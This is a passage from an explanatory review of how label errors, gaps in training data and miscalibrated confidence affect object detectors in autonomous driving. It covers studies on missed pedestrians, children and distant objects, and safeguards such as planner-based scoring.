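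Rare classes can suffer in the same way. When Zhu and colleagues gave 40% of the aerial objects a wrong class, FCOS's AP for vehicles fell only from 24.5 to 24.2, but its AP for swimming pools fell from 4.7 to zero. Rare classes are vulnerable because mislabelled objects from common classes can outnumber their correctly labelled examples. In a dataset with eight classes, including 100,000 vehicles and 1,000 pools, random errors at this rate would label about 5,700 vehicles as pools and leave only 600 real pools with the right label. The harm also depends on the detector, since Faster R-CNN's AP for pools fell only from 17.1 to 15.2 when it was trained on the same faulty labels.

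The size of the harm is still unknown for distant or half-hidden pedestrians, the case that matters most in driving. None of these experiments removed their labels as often as annotators overlook them, retrained a current detector, and counted the extra misses at a fixed rate of false positives. The relabelled KITTI images now make this test possible. Researchers could start from the new labels and delete only the boxes that the original annotators overlooked, which would reproduce real omissions while keeping the style of box drawing the same. Comparing the old training labels with the new ones would mix the effect of omissions with that of drawing style, and RT-DETR's score swung by more than 30 points depending on which style it had learned.

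## What gaps in the training data do to generalisation

A detector can also fail because its training data, even if carefully labelled, come from a different place from where it is used. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the lidar detector PointRCNN separately on five driving datasets and tested each version on all five. The datasets included KITTI, recorded on clear days around Karlsruhe, and Waymo, recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On Waymo's easiest cars, those in plain view within 30 metres, the version trained on Waymo reached an average precision of 85.3, compared with 11.9 for the version trained on KITTI.

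### Cars of the wrong size

The KITTI-trained detector found most of the American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. When the team gave each detected box the size of the real car it overlapped, without changing its position or heading, AP rose from 11.9 to 77.1. This figure is somewhat generous, since no detector gets every size exactly right. On another dataset, Argoverse, the same correction raised the KITTI-trained detector's AP to 65.7, above the 57.8 of a detector trained on Argoverse itself.

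A lidar's pulses hit only the near sides of a car, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. Popular vehicles differ in size between countries; the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, while in Germany it was a Volkswagen Golf, about four metres long.

Small size errors compound quickly in three dimensions. Suppose a predicted box lies inside the real one, but its length is 20% too small and its width and height are each 10% too small. Its IoU is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65, below the team's threshold of 0.7. From above, where height doesn't count, the IoU is 0.72 and the box passes. The KITTI-trained detector also scored higher from above, where its AP on the easy Waymo cars was 45.2.

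To test whether car size caused the failure, Wang and colleagues enlarged every labelled car in the KITTI scans, along with the laser points inside its box, until the average size matched Waymo's. They then trained the KITTI detector further on the altered scans. AP on the easy Waymo cars rose to 53.3, closing 56% of the gap without any training on American streets. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes instead gave an AP of 70.9. Adding the average size difference to the detector's predicted boxes hardly helped (16.2), because the detector already drew slightly larger boxes around larger cars and the correction overshot.

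This is good causal evidence, because the streets, the weather, the sensor and the number of scans all stayed the same. A stricter test would also have given a second detector the same extra training on unaltered scans, but extra training alone is unlikely to add 41 points. The cars may not account for the whole size difference. The comparison with factory dimensions suggested that Waymo's boxes include mirrors and antennas. Because the correction used average sizes taken from the labels, it would compensate for differences in how the boxes were drawn as well as differences in the cars. Wang and colleagues attribute the size difference to the cars, because most boxes fit the laser points tightly.

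Distant cars were harder to repair. These are AP scores on Waymo, including partly hidden cars:

| Distance | Trained on KITTI | KITTI with enlarged cars | KITTI plus ten Waymo scenes | Trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 14.0 | 60.1 | 74.1 | 87.2 |
| 30–50 m | 21.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 68.8 |
| 50–70 m | 12.0 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 41.1 |

Beyond 50 metres, neither remedy recovered half of the gap. The KITTI-trained detector also scored only 12.0 at this distance on KITTI itself, and the team suspects that KITTI has too few labelled cars that far away.

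The sensor limits what training data can achieve, because extra training scans cannot supply points that the lidar fails to record on a car. A detector trained on nuScenes, whose lidar has only 32 beams, scored 73.4 in bird's-eye view on nuScenes's own easy cars and 89.0 on Lyft's. Waymo records about ten times as many laser points per car as nuScenes. Wang and colleagues conclude that good sensors matter more in testing than in training.

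### Few labels at braking distance

How far a detector has to see depends on the car's speed. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023), in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, calculated the braking distance at 130 km/h, about 36 metres per second, with a deceleration of 7 m/s². The formula v²/2a gives 36²/14, or about 93 metres. They then counted the labelled objects beyond that distance in the front-camera images of six datasets:

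| Dataset | Vehicles beyond 93 m | Pedestrians beyond 93 m |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2,464 | 6 |
| Lyft | 1,574 | 55 |
| A2D2 (Audi) | 4 | 0 |
| KITTI, Waymo and ONCE | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the car brakes immediately. A one-second delay adds 36 metres, and a wet road adds more, so the real shortage is worse. A large dataset can still have this shortage. The Waymo images in this count contain 767,542 labelled pedestrians, and none of them is far enough away.

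Diviš and colleagues did not train a detector with and without distant objects, so their count shows that the gap exists but not what effect it has. Some of the gap also has physical causes. The Waymo lidar data stop at 75 metres, and some annotation rules exclude objects below a certain size in the image. In KITTI's camera images, a 1.7-metre-tall person 93 metres away is about 13 pixels high. Annotators could label such figures, but a detector could learn very little from them, so filling this gap takes better sensors as well as more labels. Newer datasets for heavy trucks partly address this. Abbaspour and colleagues mention MAN TruckScenes, which adds a radar that is meant for long range and also measures height.

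Test sets have the same gap, so Diviš and colleagues propose calculating AP separately for objects beyond the braking distance for each type of road. A motorway detector could then not get a good score just by detecting parked cars ten metres away.

### Children

Pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age labels to a set of street photographs and compared 33 detectors, most now outdated. The 24 best all missed a larger share of children than of adults, by about seven percentage points on average, though only 7% of the 589 people in the photographs were children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled 20,115 pedestrians in driving images by age and tested eight detectors, which missed on average 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. One of the eight,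 Faster R-CNN, missed 26.1% of the children and 5.2% of the adults, a fivefold difference.

Brandão offers two explanations. Training images may show few children, who make up less than a fifth of the French population and are often in school when researchers take the pictures. Children may also be harder to detect, because they are small and run, crouch and bend down more than adults. The same two explanations could also apply to SMIRK's failures to detect the simulated child.

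Neither study of real pedestrians separates these explanations. Li and colleagues show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, which fits the second explanation, but they do not compare children with adults of the same height in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of whether differences between groups of pedestrians persist after accounting for box height. If they do, size does not fully explain them, but posture or a lack of training examples still could.

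Li and colleagues also check the effect of "data imbalance", but only in the test set. They discard up to 80% of the adults at random and find that the gap in miss rate between children and adults remains. This is expected because a random sample of adults has about the same miss rate as all of them. The check shows that the measured gap is stable, but not whether a shortage of children in training caused it. Counting the children in training sets is difficult. According to *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which proposes a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, traditional datasets have no age labels.

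### Skin tone and gender

Two studies appear to conflict on whether detectors perform worse on pedestrians with darker skin. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight detectors on large, clearly visible pedestrians from the driving dataset BDD100K. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, average AP was 67.1 for people with lighter skin and 55.9 for those with darker skin. Li and colleagues found almost no difference in the same dataset, with average miss rates of 30.2% and 29.7%.

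Most of the disagreement comes from the IoU threshold. Li and colleagues counted a pedestrian as found at an IoU of 0.5. Wilson and colleagues also measured nearly equal scores at that threshold, 92.0 and 91.4. Wilson and colleagues' detectors found both groups about equally well but outlined darker-skinned people less precisely. For a car that only has to decide whether someone is in the way, the looser threshold is probably more relevant.

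The eight detectors were trained on COCO and never used BDD100K's training images. Those images contain 3.5 times as many labelled people with lighter skin as with darker skin, but that ratio cannot explain the detectors' 11-point gap at the strict threshold. A detector trained on BDD100K itself had a gap of 6.3 points.

Wilson and colleagues then gave darker-skinned pedestrians between two and ten times their usual weight in the loss. Both groups' scores rose, but the gap narrowed only to between 5.1 and 5.8 points, a change that could be due to chance. If the gap arose only because a small group contributes little to the average loss, the extra weight should have closed it. The experiment cannot rule out a shortage of examples as the cause, though, because it reweighted the same 789 people without adding new ones. The gap itself is also uncertain, because the test images showed only 100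 people with darker skin. The team estimates that confirming a five-point gap would take 4,000 people with darker skin and 12,000 with lighter skin.

The gender gap is even harder to explain by the number of training examples alone. The eight detectors Li and colleagues tested missed 17.3% of women and 17.2% of men by day, but 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men at night. If the only cause were that women are too rare in the training data, the gap should appear by day as well. Women may be rare specifically in night images, or their clothes may stand out less in the dark. Retraining the detectors would be the only way to find out which.

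*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compares gender classifiers trained on different datasets of face photographs. Accuracy for Black women rose from 55.0% with an older dataset, UTKFace, to 72.1% with a balanced one, but accuracy for Black men fell from 92.5% to 73.5%. The average of the two rates hardly changed, from 73.8% to 72.8%, so the balanced data mostly moved errors from Black women to Black men. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets contain different pictures as well as different proportions of each group.

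A pedestrian detector does not necessarily face this trade-off. It has to distinguish people from background but not children from adults, so adding children to its training data could help it miss fewer children without missing more adults.

### What made CLIP robust

The clearest experiments on training-data composition come from image classification. Older classifiers trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, did badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects. OpenAI's CLIP, which trains on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, did much better, and researchers wanted to know why.

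A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that a better classifier usually does better everywhere. Researchers therefore use effective robustness, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define as

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained model that does equally well on ImageNet.

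Fang and colleagues changed one possible cause at a time. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained one model on these pictures with the captions and another with the ordinary class labels. The two were equally robust, so captions alone did not help. They also trained a model on 15 million Flickr pictures without using the captions, then assigned classes using simple word matches in some of the captions. It was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures with full captions. Neither the loss function nor the wording of the text prompts made much difference, and earlier work had shown that discarding training images at random lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. That left the choice of images as the main cause, but the experiments did not show which images mattered.

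Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well on sketches because it trained on near-copies of the test images. They removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, 8.3 million out of 201 million. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to reach about 14%. CLIP kept most of its advantage, apparently because training on varied images had produced more general features.

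A sequel by some of the same researchers overturned much of that interpretation. The first study had removed sketches that looked like the test sketches and left millions of other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, built a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and graphics, and trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images:

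| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and other artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |

With dataset size, architecture and training method held constant, removing artwork from the training data more than halved accuracy on artwork, and putting some back restored that accuracy while barely reducing accuracy on photographs. Adding more photographs did not close the gap, since the relative loss on artwork was about the same with 57 million training images as with four million.

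Training on more photographs still greatly reduced the amount of artwork a model needed to reach a given accuracy. Similarly, a lidar detector trained first on Lyft or Waymo and then on 20 labelled KITTI scenes performed about as well on KITTI as one trained from scratch on 500 KITTI scenes. A large general dataset therefore seems to reduce, but not eliminate, the need for examples from a new place.

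These experiments tested artwork rather than night or fog, but they give a reason to doubt that a very large collection of daytime scenes would make a detector reliable at night. If a model trained on web images performs well in the dark, the first thing to check is how many night images it was trained on.

### Rare objects in bad conditions

Two moderate gaps can combine into a severe one. *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes* (2024) reports how well one network's output overlapped with the labels, as IoU in percent:

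| Condition | Pedestrians | Motorcyclists | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 76.4 | 53.6 |
| Night | 78.5 | 40.7 | 8.3 |
| Bad weather | 67.3 | 18.9 | 7.5 |

Detection performance falls relatively little for pedestrians at night but drops almost to zero for cyclists. This could be because cyclists at night are rare in the training data. If 1% of the labelled objects in a dataset are cyclists and 10% of its scenes show night, about one label in 1,000 would be a cyclist at night. A developer who counts cyclists and night scenes separately would not notice this shortage. However, bicycles are also thin and hard to see in the dark, and comparing performance across slices does not show how much each cause contributes.

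In tests by Li and colleagues, detectors missed an average of 17.9% of adults in dry weather and 29.1% in rain. The team suggests that drops on the camera disrupted the detectors. Training on more rainy images might help a detector recognise blurred pedestrians, but not one completely hidden by a drop.

Random collection adds examples of rare combinations very slowly. To get 1,000 more cyclists at night in the example above, a team would have to label about a million more objects. Companies with large fleets therefore search for rare cases. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which software flags likely mistakes on the road, annotators label those scenes, and developers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. They report that Tesla had gathered over nine billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. An object that appears once in a million miles would have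 appeared about 9,000 times over that distance.

However, a vehicle that meets an object records it only if something triggers the recording. The software can flag a scene if the driver brakes hard or the lidar and camera outputs conflict. If every sensor misses a child who stays on the pavement, the scene may not be recorded. The method is therefore likely to be better at filling gaps that have already caused noticeable problems than at finding unknown ones.

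### Synthetic data

Simulators and image generators can supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, which recreates hazardous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. They also mention generative world models such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, which predict how a scene will develop and let developers simulate hazards.

Simulated images may not fill a gap in practice, because they can differ from real ones in ways that matter to the detector. Li and colleagues avoided artificial weather in their tests for this reason, noting that a fog filter laid over a clear picture ignores the complicated ways in which real fog changes a scene. In the CLIP results, images in the style of the test set improved accuracy far more efficiently than images in another style, so a thousand simulated cyclists would probably improve a detector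 less than a thousand photographed ones unless the simulation were very realistic.

The enlarged KITTI cars are also a form of synthetic data, and they worked well. Wang and colleagues changed only the size of the cars, which they already knew was wrong, and kept the real sensor noise and street scenes. The software that adds signs of disease to real X-rays works the same way. Editing real data seems most promising when a developer knows exactly what is missing and can reproduce it faithfully. Car size meets both conditions, since average dimensions are available from sales figures, but the look of a wet child at dusk is much harder to reproduce.

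A developer could measure the benefit of simulated data by training one detector with 1,000 added simulated night cyclists, another with 1,000 real ones, and a third with 1,000 extra ordinary objects, then testing all three on real night images. Testing on simulated images would favour the first detector whether or not it had improved on real roads.

### When new data repair the failure

New data are most likely to repair a failure when the sensor records enough information and the added examples contain what was missing. Both conditions held for nearby American cars and for artwork, and the repairs were large. For cars beyond 50 metres, it was doubtful that the sensor recorded enough information, and the repair was partial. Adding more photographs to a dataset without artwork did not help because the added images still contained no artwork.

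Fixing a failure by adding the missing data doesn't settle whether the data or the model was at fault. People who have learned what a dog looks like can usually recognise a drawing of one, but CLIP needed millions of drawings to do well on artwork. When the gap is known and the architecture is fixed, collecting the data is usually the practical solution. It works poorly for gaps nobody has thought of, where a model that generalised better from the same images would be more useful.

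The difference in miss rates is largest and best established for children, but it remains unclear whether the gap in training data causes it. A direct test would train two detectors on copies of the same training set, one with several thousand labelled children added and the other with the same number of labelled adults of similar box height. If the first detector missed fewer children of a given height at the same false-positive rate, collecting more pictures of children would be worthwhile. If both detectors improved equally, the main problem would be that children appear small in the image, and a higher-resolution camera would probably do more to help detect them.

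## What data defects do to a model's confidence

Data defects affect a model's confidence scores as well as its detections. Contradictory labels lower the scores, while coverage gaps and labels that overstate certainty can leave them too high. In a car, later software may use the score to decide whether to keep a detection, how much to rely on the camera versus the radar, and when to prompt the driver to take over.

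### Measuring calibration

Among a calibrated detector's reports with a score of 0.8, about 80% are correct, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in new domains, puts it. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the detections into bins by score and compare each bin's mean score with its share of correct detections. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Here is an invented example:

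| Mean confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 8 points. This detector is overconfident when its confidence scores are high and underconfident when they are low, but the ECE doesn't show this because it counts every gap as positive.

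A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a detector's scores useful. If 74 of 100 detections are correct, a detector that scored all of them 0.74 would have an ECE of zero, but no threshold could separate the correct detections from the wrong ones. ECE also leaves out missed objects. A detector that reports ten boxes at 0.9, nine of them correct, is perfectly calibrated even if it missed 50 pedestrians.

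### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Sometimes an image does not contain enough information to determine what it shows. A blurred shape 100 metres away could be a pedestrian or a post, and more training images would not make it clearer. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. A person in a wheelchair may be clearly visible but look unlike anything the model trained on, in which case more examples would help.

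Ordinary training can teach a model to give blurred shapes a middling score if the training data contains such shapes and their labels vary. But it does not penalise high scores on kinds of image that are missing from the data. For example, a model's score for "pedestrian" might be 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the strength of some visual cue. If x runs from −2 to 2 in the training images, the scores run from 0.12 to 0.88. An unfamiliar object with x = 6 gets 0.998, higher than any training image, with no examples to support it. An unfamiliar object with x = 0 gets only 0.5, so a gap in the training data does not always cause overconfidence.

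### How contradictory labels lower confidence

When annotators label only some of a group of similar pedestrians, the detector's score tends towards the share they labelled. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, derive the corresponding rule for classifiers. If a share ω of the labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes, cross-entropy training leads towards

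score = (1 − ωK/(K − 1)) × true probability + ω/(K − 1).

With two classes and 20% wrong labels, a classifier's score is 0.6 × true probability + 0.2. A true probability of 0.99 becomes 0.79, and 0.70 becomes 0.62. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy is preserved, but the scores are no longer calibrated. In a small demonstration with 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell only from 0.992 to 0.984, but the scores became clearly less certain.

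Some developers replace cross-entropy with a "robust" loss, such as the mean absolute error, which still favours the right class when labels contain random errors. Olmin and Lindsten prove that robust losses do not guarantee calibration either. If a class is correct with probability 0.6 and the model gives it a score of p, the expected absolute error is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p. This is lowest at p = 1, so training favours complete confidence in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

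*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured the loss of confidence in a classifier, though not a perception model:

| Wrong training labels | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None added | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, evenly spread | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, evenly spread | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, evenly spread | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, between easily confused classes | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

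With 10% wrong labels, the expected calibration error looks slightly better than without them, although the model has gone from overconfident to underconfident. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single run. The training software also adjusted the confidence scores using data with the same errors, so the wrong training labels may not account for the whole shift.

Wrong labels in the data used to check calibration cause a separate problem. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that they change the measured accuracy but not the confidence. Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of the images that it scores at 0.9, and 10% of the test labels are flipped. The measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the model looks overconfident, and a developer who lowers its scores to match will make its calibration worse. Missing boxes also make a well-calibrated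 detector look overconfident. The correction proposed in the paper needs only the average rate of label errors in each confidence bin, which is easier to estimate than which labels are wrong.

*Why (even random) annotation errors are problematic for perception* concludes from proofs by Olmin and Lindsten that developers who want reliable uncertainties should eliminate annotation errors. Lindholm wrote the article for Kognic, an annotation company that gains from this advice, and the proofs do not show that eliminating the errors is necessary. If the errors are evenly spread and their rate is known, a developer can reverse the formula. In the two-class example, that means subtracting 0.2 from the score and dividing the result by 0.6. Errors that depend on the image are harder to undo, since no single correction works for both nearby and distant pedestrians.

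### How a majority vote raises confidence

Annotation teams often ask several people to label each object and keep the most common answer. This removes careless mistakes, but it also removes the evidence that an object is ambiguous. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a certain kind of vehicle a van and 30% would call it a car. With enough votes per vehicle, the most common answer will almost always be "van", and training will push the model's score for "van" towards 1. If a single random annotator labelled each vehicle instead, the score would tend to 0.7.

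Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built artificial data with this 70:30 split in one of three clusters. They adjusted a classifier by temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the voted labels, so a developer who had kept only those labels would have seen an improvement. But it rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the full range of answers.

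On four further datasets, fitting the adjustment to the full range of annotators' answers reduced this second error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Two of the four were medical image collections with simulated annotator disagreement. One randomly chosen answer per example was enough to fit the temperature well, so annotation teams can get much of the benefit by storing individual answers.

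Tao and colleagues treat annotator disagreement as uncertainty in the image itself, but annotators also disagree because they are tired or the instructions are vague. Even when annotators disagree about a dark shape, it is either a pedestrian or not. In a driving video, a later frame taken from closer up may show which it is, and that answer would be a better training target than the annotators' votes.

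### Training on the disagreement

Developers can also train on the vote shares directly, as soft labels. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs, about 51 for each. They trained eight network architectures on these soft labels and again on ordinary labels. Soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on familiar kinds of images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set that included unusual members of each class, such as zebras among the horses. Networks trained on soft labels were also far less confident when wrong, and only slightly less confident when right.

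The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the team chose them partly because people disagree about images this blurry. A distant pedestrian may be just as unclear. In the KITTI pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues found the most disagreement about people who were far away, badly lit or partly hidden in a crowd.

Results for object detectors are weaker so far. In the four-dataset study, Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 votes per object and compared the vote shares with six detectors' class probabilities. Their main measure, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that must move to make the two agree. If the vote is 82% van and 18% car and the detector gives 97% van and 3% car, the distance is 15 points. For COCO detections that matched a real object, the average distance ranged from 24.7 points for Faster R-CNN to 75.2 for OWL-ViT.

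Across the six detectors and four datasets, average precision did not correlate with this distance (r = −0.02). That figure includes the many low-scoring boxes that match no object. For matched detections alone, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.3, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only 24 data points. High average precision therefore does not guarantee that a detector's confidence resembles human judgement.

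The distances themselves are less certain. Four of the detectors do not output a full set of class probabilities, so the team recalibrated those detectors' scores against the original labels and then constructed the probabilities. The original labels omit many real objects, which would have made the recalibrated scores too low.

Penquitt and colleagues then trained two detectors on soft labels. RT-DETR's ECE on COCO fell from 3.0% to 2.4%, while YOLOv8's improved on only two of the four datasets. They describe RT-DETR's gains as consistent, but its agreement with the votes on Cityscapes worsened by a second distance measure, which rose from 8.3 to 9.5. They suspect that loss functions designed for ordinary labels limit the benefit.

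Annotators labelling kitchen objects in COCO chose the suggested class 90% of the time when they saw the suggestion, and 73% of the time when they didn't. Soft labels collected with suggestions can therefore be overconfident too, unless someone corrects for this bias.

Recalibration after training had a much larger effect. The team fitted a curve that converts each raw score into the observed share of correct detections, which cut YOLOv8's ECE on COCO from 9.8% to 0.17%. But they fitted and tested the curve on images from the same dataset, using the original labels, so the result does not show that the curve would work at night or in a new city.

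### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Models often become poorly calibrated in new conditions. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a detector's confidence scores can then be too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes and object sizes.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. Detection scores fell by up to 62.9% at night. DETR, a transformer-based detector, kept the smallest share of its clear-weather score, averaging about 69% across the four conditions. The three YOLO detectors were the best calibrated.

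The study attributes the decline to the conditions alone, but its clear test images came from BDD100K, so the cameras, streets and labelling rules changed along with the weather. To find out how much the coverage gap contributes, the team would need to train a second set of detectors with some bad-weather images.

Recalibration on familiar data is not a reliable fix. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that it fails for 3D detectors when conditions change, for example in heavy rain or snow. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but fog still made the detector less accurate at locating objects. In another experiment, developers chose thresholds on images like the training data and then tested the detector on a different driving dataset, where most of its errors were missed objects.

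Other software is meant to detect unfamiliar images so that the system can treat them with caution. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested how label errors affect this detection. They trained 396 image classifiers on clean or faulty labels and applied 20 detection methods to each. They scored the methods by AUC, here the probability that a method rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUC fell by more than 5%.

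The simplest way to detect unfamiliar images is to flag those on which the classifier has low confidence. This method's best AUC on CIFAR-10 was 91.3% with clean labels, 85.2% with 9% human errors, and 82.4% with the same number of evenly spread errors. Evenly spread errors lower confidence on every image, so familiar images stand out less. Human errors cluster on particular images, and the classifier can stay confident about the rest. Wei and colleagues had found that human errors reduce accuracy more, so which kind of error does more harm depends on whether the developer measures accuracy or the detection of unfamiliar images.

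Confidence was also almost useless for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones the classifier had misclassified. The median AUC was about 50%, the same as guessing, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Methods that compare an image's internal features with those of the training images did somewhat better. A follow-up, *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025), reports further gains from correcting for label noise during training.

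An unfamiliar object and a mistake on a familiar one both call for caution, so a system can request that the driver take over without distinguishing between them. Developers do need to distinguish between them when deciding what to repair, because an unfamiliar object calls for new images, while a mistake on a familiar one may call for better labels.

### How the rest of the car uses the score

A planner may also need the probability of the less likely class. In an example from Lindholm, a classifier labels a red vehicle on a crossing street as most likely an ordinary truck. If the probability that it is a fire engine on an emergency call is 0.01%, the planner can ignore that possibility, but at 49% it should prepare to give way. The top answer is the same in both cases, so an accuracy test would not reveal an error in this probability.

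A model's overconfidence can also outweigh correct evidence from another sensor. Suppose the radar data give a 90% chance of a pedestrian, but the camera's model gives 1% because it was never trained on people in rain gear. If the two sources are independent and the prior probability of a pedestrian is 50%, the software can multiply the odds: 9 × 0.0101 = 0.091, or a probability of 8%. If a well-calibrated camera model gave 30% instead, the result would be 79%. The car would probably brake only in the second case.

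If the software requests a takeover only when a detection box has a low score, a pedestrian with no box will not trigger a request. Recalibrating the scores of the other boxes does not change this, so the system also needs another trigger, such as poor visibility or a radar return that matches nothing in the camera image.

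## Whether failures on the road come from training data or system design

On the system-safety view, safeguards determine whether a perception error does harm, whatever caused the error. For example, a car can slow down for a pedestrian its detector has missed if a radar return matches nothing the detector found in the camera image. People who hold this view can accept that missing labels lead to missed detections, but they argue that good training data is not enough to make a car safe, and that a car can handle some hazards safely without it.

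### Safeguards between the detector and a collision

A car has several chances to catch a detector's mistake. A second sensor may detect what the camera missed. A tracker, which links detections of the same object from one image to the next, can keep tracking a pedestrian whom the detector misses in a few images. The planner can slow down beside parked cars whether or not the detector reports anyone behind them. Monitoring software can detect that fog is blocking the cameras' view and make the car stop or return control to the driver.

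Planning matters most when no sensor can see the hazard. On 23 January 2026, a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, and Waymo reported minor injuries. No training label could have helped a detector see the child through the SUV. A lower speed helps because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car brakes to a stop in about 8.8 metres from 40 km/h and 2.2 metres from 20 km/h.

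Developers can also reduce risk by restricting where and when the cars drive. In 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars using it could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. NHTSA records that all affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April. A later recall covered 4,488 robotaxis after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had no final fix and kept the cars off freeways. Such limits work even if nobody knows whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault, but they make the cars less useful.

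### Scoring a detector by how the car would drive

If harm depends on what the car does, a detector's score should depend on it too. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) propose such a score in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a planner on recorded drives to predict where a car will go next, given a map and the boxes around it. The planner gives a probability for each position the car might occupy at each future moment. To score a detector, they run the planner once with the labelled boxes and once with the detected ones, then measure how much the predictions differ:

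PKL = Σₜ KL( p(xₜ | labelled objects) ‖ p(xₜ | detected objects) ).

Here xₜ is the car's position at future time t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

A planner with only two options, braking and driving on, shows how the score works. Suppose it gives braking a probability of 90% with the labelled objects, but only 20% when the detector misses a pedestrian in front of the car. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the detector instead misses a parked car in a side street, the probability of braking might fall from 2% to 1%, a divergence of only 0.004. An ordinary count of missed objects would be one in both cases.

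Philion and colleagues found that their planner-based score gave less weight to distant objects, although no rule required this. They also collected scenes in which their score and standard metrics differed on which detector errors were worse. People agreed with the planner-based score 79% of the time.

Like AP, the score relies on good labels. If the annotators and the detector both miss a pedestrian but otherwise agree, the planner receives the same list of objects from each, and the divergence is zero. The score also depends on the planner. If the planner ignores pedestrians on the pavement, the score will not change when the detector misses them. Averaging over many scenes can also hide whether poor scores occurred in succession.

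Even so, planner-based scores could improve experiments on label errors. Researchers could delete the training labels of distant pedestrians, retrain the detector, and measure the change in both PKL and AP. If AP fell slightly but PKL rose sharply, that would mean the deleted labels mattered more to driving than AP suggests.

### When misses share a cause

Those who blame training data reply that safeguards work well against scattered errors but poorly against repeated ones. If a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row is one in ten billion. If the misses all share one cause, such as a gap in the training data that makes the detector miss every person in a wheelchair, the chance is 10%.

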